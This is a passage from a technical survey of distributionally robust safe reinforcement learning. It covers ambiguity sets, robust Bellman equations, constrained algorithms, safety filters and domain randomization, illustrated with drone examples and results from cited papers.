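If the loss never changes by more than *K* per metre, a penalty of *K* per metre at least cancels any gain from a move. The formula then gives the nominal expected loss plus at most *K*δ, which is also the one-step error in the earlier bound on the effect of a wrong noise model. For such a loss, a designer can meet a distributionally robust limit by tightening the ordinary limit by *K*δ.

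Breach probabilities are harder to handle when the designer must also choose the drone's actions, because an outcome switches abruptly from safe to breach at the limit. A common substitute is the conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), which is the average of the worst outcomes. If the average of the worst thousandth of outcomes is within the limit, at most a thousandth of all outcomes can lie beyond it. For the Gaussian estimate, this requires a margin of 3.37σ, compared with 3.09σ for constraining the breach probability directly. Aolaritei, Lanzetti and Dörfler (2023), in *Capture, Propagate, and Control Distributional Uncertainty*, require the worst-case CVaR over a Wasserstein set to stay within limits with flat sides. The dual turns this requirement into a finite list of convex constraints that a standard solver can handle.

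### The robust Bellman equation

So far the opponent has acted only once, but a reinforcement learning agent has to plan over many steps. *Policy Gradient Learning for Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes under Wasserstein Ambiguity* (Hafsi, Mekkaoui and colleagues, 2026) traces the foundations for this to two 2005 papers, one by Iyengar and one by Nilim and El Ghaoui. They proved that dynamic programming, which works out values backwards from later states, still works when the transition kernel is known only to lie in a set of a suitable shape. In 2012, Xu and Mannor extended the theory to distributionally robust decision processes, using sets defined by moments, such as a mean and variance, or by a series of nested regions.

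The robust value function satisfies

*V*(*s*) = max over *a* of { *r*(*s*, *a*) + γ min over P in 𝒰(*s*, *a*) of E_P[*V*(*s*′)] }

where 𝒰(*s*, *a*) is the set of next-state distributions for that state and action. The ordinary Bellman equation has a single distribution in place of the minimum. Robust value iteration starts from any guess for *V* and applies the right-hand side repeatedly. If two guesses differ by at most *D*, their expected values differ by at most *D* under every distribution in the set, and so do their worst cases. Discounting then leaves a difference of at most γ*D*, so the guesses converge to a single answer.

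Because the minimum is inside the braces, the opponent picks a separate distribution for each state and action. This is correct only if the ambiguity set is rectangular, meaning that the set of possible kernels is the product of all the sets 𝒰(*s*, *a*), so the opponent's choice for one state and action doesn't restrict its choice for any other. Hafsi and colleagues also require the choices at different times to be independent.

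Real uncertainty often lacks this structure. Suppose a steady breeze of 5 cm a second blows either left or right through a room, and the designer does not know which. The direction is the same everywhere, so the real set contains only two kernels. A rectangular set also contains a wind that always blows towards the nearer wall, left in one half of the room and right in the other. If the designer allows only the two real kernels, the worst direction depends on where the drone will spend the rest of its flight, so the opponent cannot choose it one state at a time. Chi, Chen and Wei (2025), in *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, explain that the assumption is made for tractability. It also adds extra caution. A weaker version, *s*-rectangularity, requires independence only between states, so the distributions for different actions in the same state can be linked.

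For safety, the value can be a probability of failure. *Distributionally Robust Safety Verification for Markov Decision Processes* (Mazumdar, Hou and Wisniewski, 2024) defines the robust safety function of a fixed policy as the highest probability of reaching an unsafe state before a goal state, over a rectangular set of Wasserstein-1 balls.

In a simple example, a drone moves along a line of four positions, 1 m apart, with a wall at position 0 and the goal at position 3. From position 2, the drone reaches the goal with probability 0.9 and slips back to position 1 with probability 0.1. From position 1, it moves up to position 2 with probability 0.9 and hits the wall with probability 0.1. Under this nominal kernel, the probability of hitting the wall before reaching the goal is 1.1% from position 2 and 11% from position 1.

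Now give the opponent a radius of 5 cm at each position. At position 2, its best move is to take probability 0.05 from position 1 and put it on the wall, 1 m away. At position 1, it has to take the probability from position 2, which is 2 m from the wall, so it can move only 0.025. If *u*₁ and *u*₂ are the failure probabilities from the two positions, then

*u*₂ = 0.05 + 0.05*u*₁

*u*₁ = 0.125 + 0.875*u*₂

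The values start at zero. The first update raises them to 5% from position 2 and 12.5% from position 1, the second raises them to 5.6% and 16.9%, and they settle at 5.9% and 17.6%.

Most of the increase at position 2 comes from a direct jump to the wall, to which the nominal kernel assigns zero probability. A KL ball cannot add that jump. With a radius of 0.01 at each position, it raises the failure probability from position 2 only to 2.4%. If the designer estimated the nominal kernel from a few hundred transitions, a jump that never occurred in the data could still be possible, and the KL ball would not protect against it.

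Even on a large problem, duality again reduces the search over all distributions on the state space, made for every state and action at each update, to a search over one variable. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) gives the formulas for two other sets. With a total variation ball of radius ρ, the opponent moves probability ρ from the best next states to the worst one. With a ball based on the chi-squared divergence, which averages squared relative differences in probability, the formula caps the highest values, then subtracts √ρ times the standard deviation of the capped values. For their Wasserstein set, Mazumdar and colleagues solve a finite convex program at each update, which gives an upper bound on the robust safety function.

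### A value function with no cliffs

Wasserstein sets also fix a problem with the earlier cost bounds, which guarantee a finite slope *K* for the value function only when γ times the stretch factor *L*ₓ is below 1.

Wang and Blanchet construct a system that violates this condition. Its state lies between 0 and 1 and doubles at every step until it reaches 1. With a discount factor of 0.71 and a suitable Lipschitz reward, the value function is the square root of the state, which has infinite slope at zero. They prove that, for any positive radius, the worst-case value over a Wasserstein set has a finite slope wherever the state is bounded. The proof for next-state sets assumes that the nominal kernel is Lipschitz in the state and that there are limits on how fast rewards and values can grow.

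The argument compares two nearby states whose nominal next-state distributions are a distance ρ apart. The ball of radius δ around one distribution fits inside the ball of radius δ + ρ around the other, so the worst case over the smaller ball is no worse than the worst case over the larger one. For non-negative rewards, the dual problem bounds the effect of the extra radius. If *H* is the nominal expected value, the dual variable λ never needs to exceed *H*/δ, because a larger λ would make the λδ term exceed *H*. Enlarging the radius by ρ therefore changes the worst case by at most *H*ρ/δ.

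The resulting limit on the slope grows as 1/δ, so the guarantee is very weak when the radius δ is very small. The theorem also assumes continuous rewards, so it doesn't cover a penalty that jumps when the drone touches the wall. The effect is specific to Wasserstein sets. A KL ball changes nothing in the doubling system, because the opponent can only reweight possible outcomes and a deterministic system has only one.

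### Carrying the set forward in time

The robust Bellman equation lets the opponent choose again at every step. A planner that fixes the drone's commands for the next ten seconds instead needs the set of possible position distributions at each of those seconds.

Aolaritei and colleagues show that moving the nominal distribution forward while keeping the same radius around it can make the ball much too small or much too large. If the dynamics double every deviation, a Wasserstein-1 radius of 2 mm should grow to 4 mm. If they erase every deviation, only one distribution is left, so the radius should shrink to zero. Multiplying the radius by the largest stretch factor keeps the ball from being too small, but in several dimensions it can make the ball larger than necessary. For example, if a system doubles vertical deviations and erases sideways ones, the enlarged ball still allows for sideways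 errors.

Their solution for linear dynamics keeps the limit on the opponent's total transport cost fixed but redefines that cost. The transport cost of moving the next state by some amount becomes that of the smallest change in the noise that would produce the same movement. With this definition, the set of next-state distributions is again a ball around the transformed nominal distribution. The result is exact if the noise can move the state in every direction. Otherwise, the ball contains the true set and possibly some extra distributions.

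To cover several steps, Aolaritei and colleagues treat all the pushes so far as one long vector. The position-holding drone's offset after two seconds, 0.81*x*₀ + 0.9*w*₀ + *w*₁, is linear in that vector. They measure the budget as an average squared distance, so its square root is the Wasserstein-2 distance. If the pushes are independent and share one unknown distribution within a budget ε of the nominal one, the distribution of the vector of *t* pushes is within a budget of *t*ε of its nominal distribution, because squared distances in separate coordinates add.

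Suppose the budget for one push is 4 mm², a Wasserstein-2 radius of 2 mm. After ten seconds the budget for the vector of ten pushes is 40 mm². The squares of the weights 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on add up to 4.62, so the drone's position distribution lies in a ball of radius √(40 × 4.62), or 13.6 mm. After 50 seconds the radius is 32 mm.

For this drone, the simple recursion from earlier does better than this method, with a limit of 13.0 mm after ten seconds and never more than 20 mm. The method propagates the ball of push sequences through the dynamics exactly, but the ball is larger than necessary because it includes sequences in which the pushes depend on each other or their distribution changes over time, both of which the starting assumption excludes.

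The method is more useful when uncertainty grows at different rates in different directions. If the pushes have a combined effect of 2 in one direction and 0.5 in another, the same budget can move all the probability four times as far in the first direction as in the second. A single radius would have to cover the larger movement in both directions.

It also separates the effects of two parts of the controller. The command is *Kx* + *v*, where *K* is now the strength of the autopilot's response to the offset and *v* is a planned movement. Changing *v* only shifts the set, while changing *K* alters its size and shape. If the autopilot removed half of any offset each second instead of a tenth, the ten-second radius would fall from 13.6 mm to 7.3 mm. Neither *K* nor *v* changes the budget *t*ε, which shrinks only if the designer learns more about the wind.

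Aolaritei and colleagues illustrate the method on a two-dimensional linear system with only five recorded noise sequences. They first looked for the smallest region that would contain the state after ten steps, with the worst-case CVaR taken over the worst 5% of outcomes. With a small radius, the region closely fitted the final states from the five recorded sequences but missed many from new sequences. Larger radii gave larger regions that contained the new states well. They then planned commands to steer the system into a square target. With a radius of zero, the system ended at the edge of the target under the recorded sequences and often missed it under new ones. With larger radii, the commands steered the system further inside the target and it reached the target at a slightly higher control cost. The results are plots from one small system, without failure rates, so they demonstrate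 the mechanism but give little indication of how large the benefit would be elsewhere.

For nonlinear dynamics, Aolaritei and colleagues (2022) showed that a ball of noise distributions still maps exactly to a ball of state distributions if each noise value leads to a different state and every state is reachable. In other cases, they give a larger ball that contains the true set of state distributions.

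The guarantee for the vector of pushes assumes the pushes are independent, so it does not cover the persistent wind from earlier unless the designer enlarges the budget. The opponent in the robust Bellman equation can imitate that wind because it picks a new distribution at every step, but each distribution must lie within the radius. After a push of 20 cm, the next push in the persistent wind averages 16 cm, so a Wasserstein ball that includes it needs a radius of at least 16 cm, which is 80 times the 2 mm radius that already required a margin of more than 2 m.

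## Distributionally robust algorithms for safe reinforcement learning

The robust Bellman equation gives worst-case values when the ambiguity set is known and the agent has a single goal. A safe agent also has to keep its worst-case cost within a limit, and it has to estimate both worst cases from sampled transitions. The usual statement of its problem is a robust CMDP:

max over π of min over P of *J*ᵣ(π, P), subject to max over P of *J*ₖ(π, P) ≤ *B*

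Here π is the policy, P is any transition kernel in the ambiguity set, *J*ᵣ and *J*ₖ are the expected total reward and cost, and *B* is the budget.

### Worst cases from extra simulators

Mankowitz, Calian and colleagues presented an early algorithm for this problem in *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification* (2020). As far as they knew, nobody had investigated how misspecification affects an agent's ability to satisfy its constraints.

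The agent acts in an ordinary simulator. At every step, three modified simulators, for example with longer or shorter poles on a cart, also compute the next state from the same state and action. The algorithm keeps separate value functions for reward and cost. It updates the reward value using whichever of these next states is worst for reward, and the cost value using whichever is worst for cost. This is the robust Bellman equation with only a handful of transition kernels in the ambiguity set.

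The algorithm combines the two values using a Lagrange multiplier λ. The agent maximises its worst-case reward minus λ times its worst-case cost. The algorithm raises λ when the estimated worst-case cost is above the budget and lowers λ when the estimate is below it.

The researchers first trained ordinary constrained agents on ten tasks and then changed the simulated bodies. The agents had met their cost limits in training, but as the changes grew, their rewards fell and their costs rose. The researchers also compared several agents on six tasks, each with nine or ten parameter values that the agents had not trained on. The table gives averages for two underlying learning algorithms, D4PG and DMPO. The overshoot is the amount by which the average cost per episode exceeds its limit, or zero if it does not.

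| Where the agent uses the worst case | Reward, D4PG | Overshoot, D4PG | Reward, DMPO | Overshoot, DMPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 673 | 0.18 | 599 | 0.19 |
| Reward only | 708 | 0.17 | 686 | 0.19 |
| Cost only | 684 | 0.11 | 674 | 0.12 |
| Both | 734 | 0.10 | 752 | 0.10 |

Making only the reward robust barely improved safety. Making the cost robust cut the overshoot by around 40%, but the best agents' average overshoot was still about as large as the limit, which was 0.1 or 0.115 in the four tasks that the paper describes in detail. On a walking robot with altered thighs, however, the robust agents stayed far below their limit, and Mankowitz and colleagues suggest that these agents may have been too cautious there.

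### Two winds that cannot both be blowing

The algorithm lets the reward and the cost have different worst cases. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses a two-state system to show that the Lagrangian method can fail when these worst cases differ.

The system can be pictured as a drone that earns a reward of 1 for every second at its post but must also spend some time on a charging pad. At its post, the drone can stay or try to reach the pad. Depending on the wind, an attempt succeeds with a probability between 25% and 75%. After a second on the pad, the drone always returns to its post.

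The reward is lowest when the wind lets 75% of attempts succeed, because every success takes the drone away from its post, while charging is worst when only 25% succeed. A designer who wants to guarantee both the reward and charging has to plan for each of these winds, even though no single wind is the worst for both.

If the success probability were known, each discounted second the drone spent on the pad would be one fewer at the post, so the possible combinations of reward and charging would lie on a straight line. With a Lagrange multiplier of 1 per second of charging, all of these combinations would have the same Lagrangian score, and the best score would equal the best reward the drone can earn while meeting its requirement. This equality, called strong duality, holds for ordinary CMDPs under mild conditions.

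Now let the success probability be uncertain, with a discount factor of 0.5 and a required discounted charging time of 0.1.

| Policy | Guaranteed charging time | Guaranteed reward |
|---|---|---|
| Never tries for the pad | 0 | 2 |
| Tries 42% of the time | 0.1 | 1.727 |
| Always tries | 0.222 | 1.455 |

A straight line between the first and last policies passes through a reward of 1.755 at a charging time of 0.1. The middle policy is below that line, so one of the two extremes scores higher for any value of the Lagrange multiplier. Never trying scores highest when the multiplier is below about 2.45, and always trying scores highest above that. A Lagrangian method can therefore miss the middle policy, which is the best fixed trying rate that meets the requirement, and swing between never charging the drone and charging it more than twice as much as it needs.

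The gap between 1.727 and 1.755 is small in this example, and Ma and colleagues note that a Lagrangian algorithm may still converge despite a gap. Mankowitz and colleagues also show that such a method can be useful. But the usual proof that it finds the best safe policy no longer works.

*Efficient Policy Optimization in Robust Constrained MDPs with Iteration Complexity Guarantees* (Ganguly, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) explains why robust value iteration cannot treat the reward minus the cost times a Lagrange multiplier as a single reward, even if the designer knows the right multiplier. Doing so would use one worst-case kernel for the combination, whereas the robust CMDP allows one kernel for the reward and another for the cost.

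### Working on one goal at a time

Both of these papers drop the multiplier. Their algorithms estimate the current policy's worst-case reward and costs, then use these estimates to decide whether to improve the reward or one of the costs next.

RRPO, the algorithm of Ma and colleagues, builds on CRPO, a 2021 algorithm by Xu, Liang and Lan. CRPO reduces a cost when it is over its limit and otherwise raises the reward. RRPO uses worst-case values instead of ordinary ones. It also records the best reward among acceptable policies so far, and goes back to raising the reward if the reward falls too far below that record.

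After *T* iterations, RRPO's reward shortfall and constraint violation are each at most of order 1/√*T* + *c*. The constant *c* is the largest total variation distance between the next-state distributions that any two kernels in the ambiguity set assign to the same state and action. More training shrinks the 1/√*T* term but not *c*. The first version of the paper omitted *c*, an error revealed in the public review discussion.

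This restriction is serious because *c* is large when the designer is very unsure about the kernel. *c* can also be large for a set that looks small. For example, a Wasserstein ball of radius 2 mm around perfectly calm air contains a steady push of 2 mm. The total variation distance between that push and calm air is the maximum possible, so the bound guarantees very little for such a set.

Ma and colleagues tested RRPO in a mountain-car task and a grid world with a short route past hazards and a longer, safer one. In the grid world, the agent always moved as intended during training but sometimes slipped during the test. They report that RRPO stayed safe in the worst case, while CRPO could break the safety limit.

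Ganguly and colleagues combine the task cost and the limits in a single quantity and minimise it:

max{ task cost / λ, largest excess over any limit }

Here λ is a large constant, not a multiplier that the algorithm adjusts. Suppose λ is 200. A policy with a task cost of 40 that exceeds its limit by 0.5 scores 0.5. A policy with a task cost of 60 that meets its limit scores 0.3, and the algorithm prefers it because lower scores are better. A policy with a task cost of 40 that exceeds its limit by 0.1 scores 0.2, which is better than both. The method allows small violations, and a larger λ makes them smaller.

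If the designer knows that the best policy meets its limits with some slack ξ, the algorithm can add ξ to every excess. Its policy then meets every limit in the worst case and comes within ε of the best task cost after a number of iterations proportional to 1/(ε²ξ²). Without a known slack, the policy may exceed a limit by up to ε and the number of iterations grows as 1/ε⁴, so halving ε takes 16 times as many iterations.

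The proof assumes that γ*p* ≤ β*p*₀ for every next state, where *p* is its probability under any kernel in the set, *p*₀ is its nominal probability and β is below 1. Ganguly and colleagues explain that this stops the opponent from using transitions that the nominal kernel rules out. It also limits how much the opponent can raise the probability of any other transition. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, *p* can be at most about 1% larger than *p*₀, so the opponent could raise a 10% chance of a gust only to about 10.1%. At this discount factor, the theorem would not cover the KL ball of radius 0.01 in the earlier example, which let the opponent make a breach eight times as likely.

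Ganguly and colleagues did not enforce this condition in their experiments and used λ = 50 throughout, without assuming a known slack. They compared their algorithm with an earlier one by Kitamura and colleagues, which repeatedly guesses the best achievable task cost and checks whether a policy can attain it. In one test, a swimmer moves between six islands, and the danger grows towards one end. The new algorithm found a policy within the limit in 49 seconds. The earlier one ran for between 191 and 290 seconds, depending on the discount factor, and did not find one. In a randomly generated problem with 15 states and 20 actions, the new algorithm earned more reward and stayed within its limit. These problems are small enough that an algorithm can store a separate value for every state. Ganguly and colleagues also report good results with neural networks on a cart-pole task, but they have no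 convergence guarantee for that version.

### The value of remembering

The drone with the charging pad can achieve a guaranteed reward of 1.755 if it makes a random choice before each flight and remembers it. With 45% probability, it tries for the pad at every opportunity during the flight; otherwise, it never tries. Its guaranteed charging time, averaged over flights, is 0.45 × 0.222, or 0.1. A policy that uses only the drone's current state cannot do this because it cannot remember the choice.

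*Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust CMDP* (Ganguly and Ghosh, 2025) shows that memory can help even when a policy doesn't choose its actions at random. Suppose a drone has to deliver parcels and must charge its battery at least once per flight on average. On the first leg, the wind takes it to a customer or to a charger with equal probability. On the second leg, it chooses between the two. A drone that remembers the first leg can choose the one it hasn't visited, so every flight has one delivery and one charge whatever the wind does.

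Suppose the drone forgets the first leg, and the opponent can shift the 50% probability by up to five percentage points in either direction. In the worst case for charging, only 45% of first legs reach the charger, so the drone has to pick the charger on 55% of second legs. In the worst case for deliveries, only 45% of first legs reach a customer, and the second leg adds another 45%, so the drone can guarantee only 0.9 deliveries per flight. The loss shrinks to zero as the maximum shift does.

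In ordinary CMDPs and in robust problems without constraints, policies that depend only on the current state are good enough. Ganguly and Ghosh conclude that earlier robust CMDP algorithms, including those of Ma and colleagues and of Ganguly and colleagues, can miss the best policy because they consider only policies of this kind. They therefore add the remaining budget to the state. The delivery drone's policy could then depend on both its position and whether it still needs to charge.

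The RCVI algorithm first samples next states for every state, action and time step. It then works backwards from the end of the episode. For each state and remaining budget, it solves a small linear program to find the mix of actions with the highest worst-case reward among those that meet that budget in the worst case.

This condition is stricter than a limit on the average over flights. A drone that charged twice on calm days and not at all on windy ones could average one charge per flight, but the algorithm makes it charge on windy days too whenever possible. The guarantee of near-optimal reward therefore appears to hold only relative to policies that meet the stricter condition.

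For total variation and chi-squared sets, the upper bound on the number of samples needed for an error of ε grows as |S||A|*H*⁵/ε², where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions and *H* is the number of steps. Doubling the length of a flight multiplies this bound by 32. With 100 states, ten actions, 100 steps and an error of 1, the expression is 10 trillion, before constants and logarithms, though the algorithm may need far fewer samples. For KL sets, the bound also contains 1/ζ², where ζ is the smallest nonzero transition probability. If the rarest gust has a probability of 0.001, that factor is a million.

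The agent must also be able to query a simulator for the outcome of any action in any state, which is impossible with a real drone. In tests on the swimmer and the random problem, the new algorithm converged faster than robust CRPO and the algorithm of Ganguly and colleagues. On the swimmer, all three ended with the same reward, so the only visible benefit of the extra memory there was faster convergence. On the random problem, the new algorithm satisfied the limit most of the time.

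### A risk measure in place of an opponent

Few of these guarantees carry over to neural networks, where an agent cannot visit every state or search over every kernel. RAMU, the method in Queeney and Benosman (2023), *Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty for Distributionally Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning*, collects data in one training environment and changes the next states afterwards, without needing an opponent or extra simulators.

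The designer starts with a distribution over transition kernels instead of a single nominal kernel. In the experiments, Queeney and Benosman produce it by stretching or shrinking each observed movement. If the state changed from *s* to *s*′, the altered next state is

*s* + (*s*′ − *s*)(1 + *x*)

where *x* is drawn uniformly between −0.2 and 0.2, separately for each coordinate. The average size of the change is 10%. If a drone moved 50 cm towards a wall in training, the altered versions have it moving between 40 and 60 cm.

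For each recorded transition, the algorithm draws five values of *x* and calculates five Bellman targets. A Bellman target is the immediate reward or cost plus the discounted value of the next state, and the agent trains its value functions to match it. RAMU has to reduce the five targets to one number, which it does with a risk measure. The ordinary average is the simplest example. CVaR averages only the worst outcomes. Both belong to a family that sorts the outcomes from worst to best and gives the *i*-th worst of *n* the weight

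*g*(*i*/*n*) − *g*((*i* − 1)/*n*)

where *g* is a concave function that rises from 0 to 1. Concavity ensures that a worse outcome never gets less weight than a better one. The main experiments use the Wang transform, *g*(*u*) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(*u*) + 0.75), where Φ is again the normal distribution function. With five outcomes, the weights are 46%, 23%, 15%, 10% and 6%.

Suppose the five cost targets are 10, 6, 4, 3 and 2. Their average is 5, but RAMU trains the cost value towards 7.0 because it gives the highest target the largest weight. For rewards, it sorts the targets in the opposite order, so the lowest gets the largest weight. Nothing else in the learning algorithm has to change.

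Queeney and Benosman prove that this is equivalent to a distributionally robust problem. A risk measure of this kind equals the worst average an opponent could produce by reweighting the outcomes within certain limits. With CVaR over the worst fifth, for example, the opponent can make any outcome up to five times as likely, so it puts all the weight on the worst fifth. RAMU therefore protects against a set of distributions over kernels, although the algorithm only sorts five numbers. Repeated updates also converge, for the same reason as with the robust Bellman equation.

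The opponent can only reweight kernels that the designer's distribution already includes. If none of them changes a movement by more than 20%, RAMU offers no protection against larger changes, whatever the risk measure. Because the rule changes each movement by a percentage, it also leaves a movement of zero unchanged. If the drone hovered perfectly still in training, all five altered next states are the same as the original, and the set excludes an unexpected breeze that pushes a hovering drone 5 cm a second.

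The method optimizes for the worst-case kernel but still averages over the noise within each kernel. As in an ordinary CMDP, a policy can therefore stay within the limit even if a few flights go terribly.

### Five control tasks with a budget of 100

Queeney and Benosman tested RAMU on five simulated tasks: swinging up a pole on a cart, and walking and running with a two-legged and a four-legged robot. Each episode had 1,000 steps. A step incurred a cost of 1 if the system was outside a set range, such as a limit on joint speed, and the cost budget was 100. The researchers trained each method five times per task and tested every policy for ten episodes in each of a range of altered environments. Reward and cost in the table are relative to standard safe learning.

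| Method | Share of policies within budget | Average reward | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard safe learning (CRPO) | 51% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| RAMU, Wang transform | 80% | 1.08 | 0.51 |
| RAMU, ordinary average | 74% | 1.05 | 0.67 |
| Adversarial training | 82% | 1.05 | 0.48 |
| Domain randomization, same parameter as the test | 76% | 1.14 | 0.72 |
| Domain randomization, different parameter | 55% | 1.02 | 1.02 |

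RAMU raised the share of safe policies from 51% to 80% without extra simulators. Most of this gain came from altering the next states, since doing so with an ordinary average instead of a risk measure raised the share to 74%. The risk measure added the other six points and further reduced the cost.

In adversarial training, a second agent took control 5% of the time and chose actions that raised the cost. This method did slightly better than RAMU overall because of its results on the four-legged robot, but RAMU was safer on the other three tasks. The second agent's actions could also be dangerous on a real machine. Domain randomization got the most reward when it varied the parameter that the researchers later changed in the test. When it varied a different parameter, it was hardly safer than standard learning.

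The differences between 76%, 80% and 82% mean little, because there were only five training runs per task and these averages have no confidence intervals. The gap between 51% and 80% is more convincing, but the researchers chose an average change of 10% after comparing four sizes on two of the tasks in altered environments. Larger changes made the policies safer but reduced their reward. A designer who does not know what will change at deployment cannot make that comparison.

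According to the appendix, the altered environments varied the pole's length from 0.75 to 1.25 times its normal value, the length of the two-legged robot's torso from 0.1 to 0.5 (normally 0.3), and the density of the four-legged robot's torso from 0.5 to 1.5 times its normal value. The mismatched version of domain randomization instead varied the pole's mass or the friction with the ground.

Each of these changes lasts for the whole episode and has the same effect whenever the robot takes the same action in the same state. If the designer counts model error as part of the disturbance *w*, the changes resemble a bias that depends on the state. No test made random pushes stronger, heavier-tailed or persistent. Mankowitz and colleagues also varied physical parameters, such as pole mass and torso length. Both sets of results are therefore good evidence that robust training helps when a robot's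 body differs from the simulated one, but much weaker evidence that it helps when the noise distribution is wrong.

The definition of "safe" here is also fairly lenient, because a policy within budget could still spend a tenth of every episode outside its permitted range.

### Moving each observed state to a worse one

In *Optimal Transport Perturbations for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Robustness Guarantees*, Queeney, Ozcan and colleagues (2023) choose the altered next states deliberately instead of drawing them at random as RAMU does. Their ambiguity set contains every next-state distribution within a given transport cost of the observed one. They prove that the agent can find the worst case in this set by moving each observed next state to a worse one. The agent learns one rule for moves that lower the reward and another for moves that raise the safety cost. As in RAMU, the altered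 transitions are used only in the calculation, so they never affect the system while it collects data.

In the experiments, the cost of altering a movement is its average squared relative change. For a single coordinate, a 10% change has a cost of 0.01 and a doubling has a cost of 1. With a budget of 0.01, the opponent can alter every movement by 10% or double 1% of them. This set includes rare, large changes that RAMU's 20% cap excludes. But no finite budget allows a change in a coordinate that did not move in training, so the set still excludes the breeze on the hovering drone. The theorem allows other cost functions, and ordinary squared distance would include that breeze.

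Queeney and colleagues tested the method on control tasks from the same suite and report that it was significantly safer than standard safe learning. They do not directly address safety during exploration, and suggest combining the method with a mechanism that corrects unsafe actions.

### A safety filter for a set of distributions

A safety filter is one such mechanism, and it can also use an ambiguity set. In the earlier drone example, the drone is 1 m from the wall, and the filter must keep its next gap above a floor of 0.5 m. Here the filter is assumed to allow a 1% chance of falling below the floor, and the nominal wind is Gaussian with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.1 m. The ambiguity set determines the margin, which determines how far the drone may move.

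| Ambiguity set | Margin above the floor | Furthest permitted move towards the wall |
|---|---|---|
| The Gaussian estimate alone | 0.23 m | 0.27 m |
| KL ball, radius 0.01 | 0.29 m | 0.21 m |
| Wasserstein-1 ball, radius 2 mm | 0.47 m | 0.03 m |
| Every distribution with the same mean and variance | 0.99 m | None: it must retreat by about 0.5 m |

If the designer tightens the limit to 0.1%, the Wasserstein margin is the 2.34 m calculated earlier. The drone would have to retreat 1.84 m in one second, which its motors cannot do, so the filter would have no acceptable action. The filter would need a fallback, such as moving away as fast as possible, and the 0.1% guarantee would no longer hold.

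In a system with finitely many states, a filter can look more than one step ahead. Such a filter, often called a shield, blocks an action if the probability of eventual failure would be too high even with a fixed backup policy taking over afterwards. The robust safety function of Mazumdar and colleagues gives the worst-case version of that probability. In the earlier example with four positions, using it raised the estimated risk at position 2 from 1.1% to 5.9%. With a limit of 5%, an ordinary shield would let the drone enter position 2, but a robust one would not.

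The trained policies above have to relearn their values when the designer changes the ambiguity set. A filter or shield can leave the policy unchanged and recalculate only its own margins or probabilities. It also protects the system during training, as long as the ambiguity set contains the true wind. But a filter does not take the task into account. If a policy keeps proposing moves of 60 cm towards the wall, the filter will shorten almost all of them, whereas an agent that learned with the same ambiguity set could have chosen a different route.

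## Training across many simulated environments

Distributionally robust methods need a set of alternatives and a way to find or approximate the worst one. Many engineers who train robots in simulation skip that search and use domain randomization instead. At the start of each training flight, the simulator draws the drone's mass, its motor strength and the wind at random from ranges the designer chose, and a single policy learns from all the flights.

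### The case for randomization

Domain randomization changes only how the simulator sets up each episode, so the learning algorithm stays the same however large the policy is. A single graphics processor can simulate thousands of environments in parallel. Robust methods, by contrast, typically require significant changes to an existing training pipeline, according to *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025). *SPiDR* describes domain randomization as the de facto tool for moving policies from simulators to real robots.

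The designer can also describe the uncertainty in physical units. A range of 0.9 to 1.1 kg for the drone's mass is easier to check than a Wasserstein radius of 2 mm.

Randomization also avoids the extra caution that rectangularity causes. If a steady breeze may blow either left or right through a room, a randomized simulator picks one direction per flight and keeps it, so the policy never trains against an impossible wind that always blows towards the nearer wall. A policy with memory could work out the direction in the first few seconds and correct for it.

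### What the average hides

Suppose the drone may spend at most 2 seconds per flight near the wall, on average over ten equally likely simulated winds. A policy that spends 0.5 seconds there in nine of the winds and 15.5 seconds in the tenth meets this limit exactly. But the real room has only one wind. If it is the tenth, the drone averages almost eight times its limit, and more flights will not lower that average.

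The range of randomization is also a noise model, and it can leave out conditions that change at deployment. In Queeney and Benosman's tests, such an omission cut the share of policies within their safety budget from 76% to 55%. Widening the range does not necessarily solve this. In one experiment, As and colleagues trained a simulated race car with a throttle parameter between 0.4 and 0.6, then widened the range in stages to between 0.1 and 0.9. The car broke its safety limit every time in the test simulator, which included tyre forces that the training simulator left out.

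They also construct an example in which randomization fails however close the simulators are to reality. In drone terms, two routes lead to a spot where the drone earns a reward every second but also incurs a cost. In every simulator, the first route reaches the spot 55% of the time and the second 50%. In reality the figures are 60% and 55%, and the cost limit allows the drone to reach the spot at most 55% of the time. The agent picks the first route because it earns more and meets the limit exactly in simulation, but in reality that route breaks the limit. Giving some simulators more weight would not help, because all of them have the same error.

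### Turning disagreement into a safety cost

SPiDR keeps domain randomization and adds a penalty to the safety cost. The penalty comes from a variant of the earlier bound on how far a wrong kernel can move the expected cost:

real cost ≤ average simulated cost + γ/(1 − γ) × *K* × average kernel distance

The earlier bound used the largest kernel distance at any state and action. This one averages the distance over the simulators and over the states and actions the policy visits in them. For the position-holding drone, an error of 5 cm everywhere could add about 45 to the expected cost. If the simulators make that error only in a draughty corner where the drone spends a tenth of its time, the error can add at most 4.5. The agent can therefore lower its risk by avoiding places where the simulators are wrong.

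Nobody can measure these distances without data from the real system, so SPiDR uses the disagreement between simulators instead. At each training step, one simulator moves the drone to its next state. The algorithm also gives the same state and action to *n* other simulators with randomly drawn parameters and collects their predictions. It calculates the variance of each coordinate of the predicted next state and adds these variances to get *v*(*s*, *a*). It then records the cost of the step as

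*c*(*s*, *a*) + λ*v*(*s*, *a*)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Any method for solving a CMDP can train on these costs.

Suppose four simulators predict gaps of 0.48, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.52 m after a gentle move. The variance is 0.0002 m², so with λ = 100 per square metre the penalty is 0.02. After a fast move, they predict 0.40, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.60 m. The spread is five times as wide, so the variance is 25 times as large and the penalty is 0.5, which counts as much as half a second near the wall. SPiDR does not search for a worst case, unlike the algorithm of Mankowitz and colleagues, which also used extra simulators.

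To choose λ, the designer measures the typical size of *v* in simulation and picks a range of values that make the penalty about as large as the ordinary cost. The first real deployment uses the largest of these values, and later deployments lower λ until the real cost approaches its limit. The safety of the first deployment therefore depends on the designer's initial guess.

### What the guarantee assumes

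As and colleagues prove that a policy meets its limit in reality if the penalty is at least as large as the error term in the bound. The proof again requires a value function with a finite slope *K*, which may not exist when the cost jumps at a limit.

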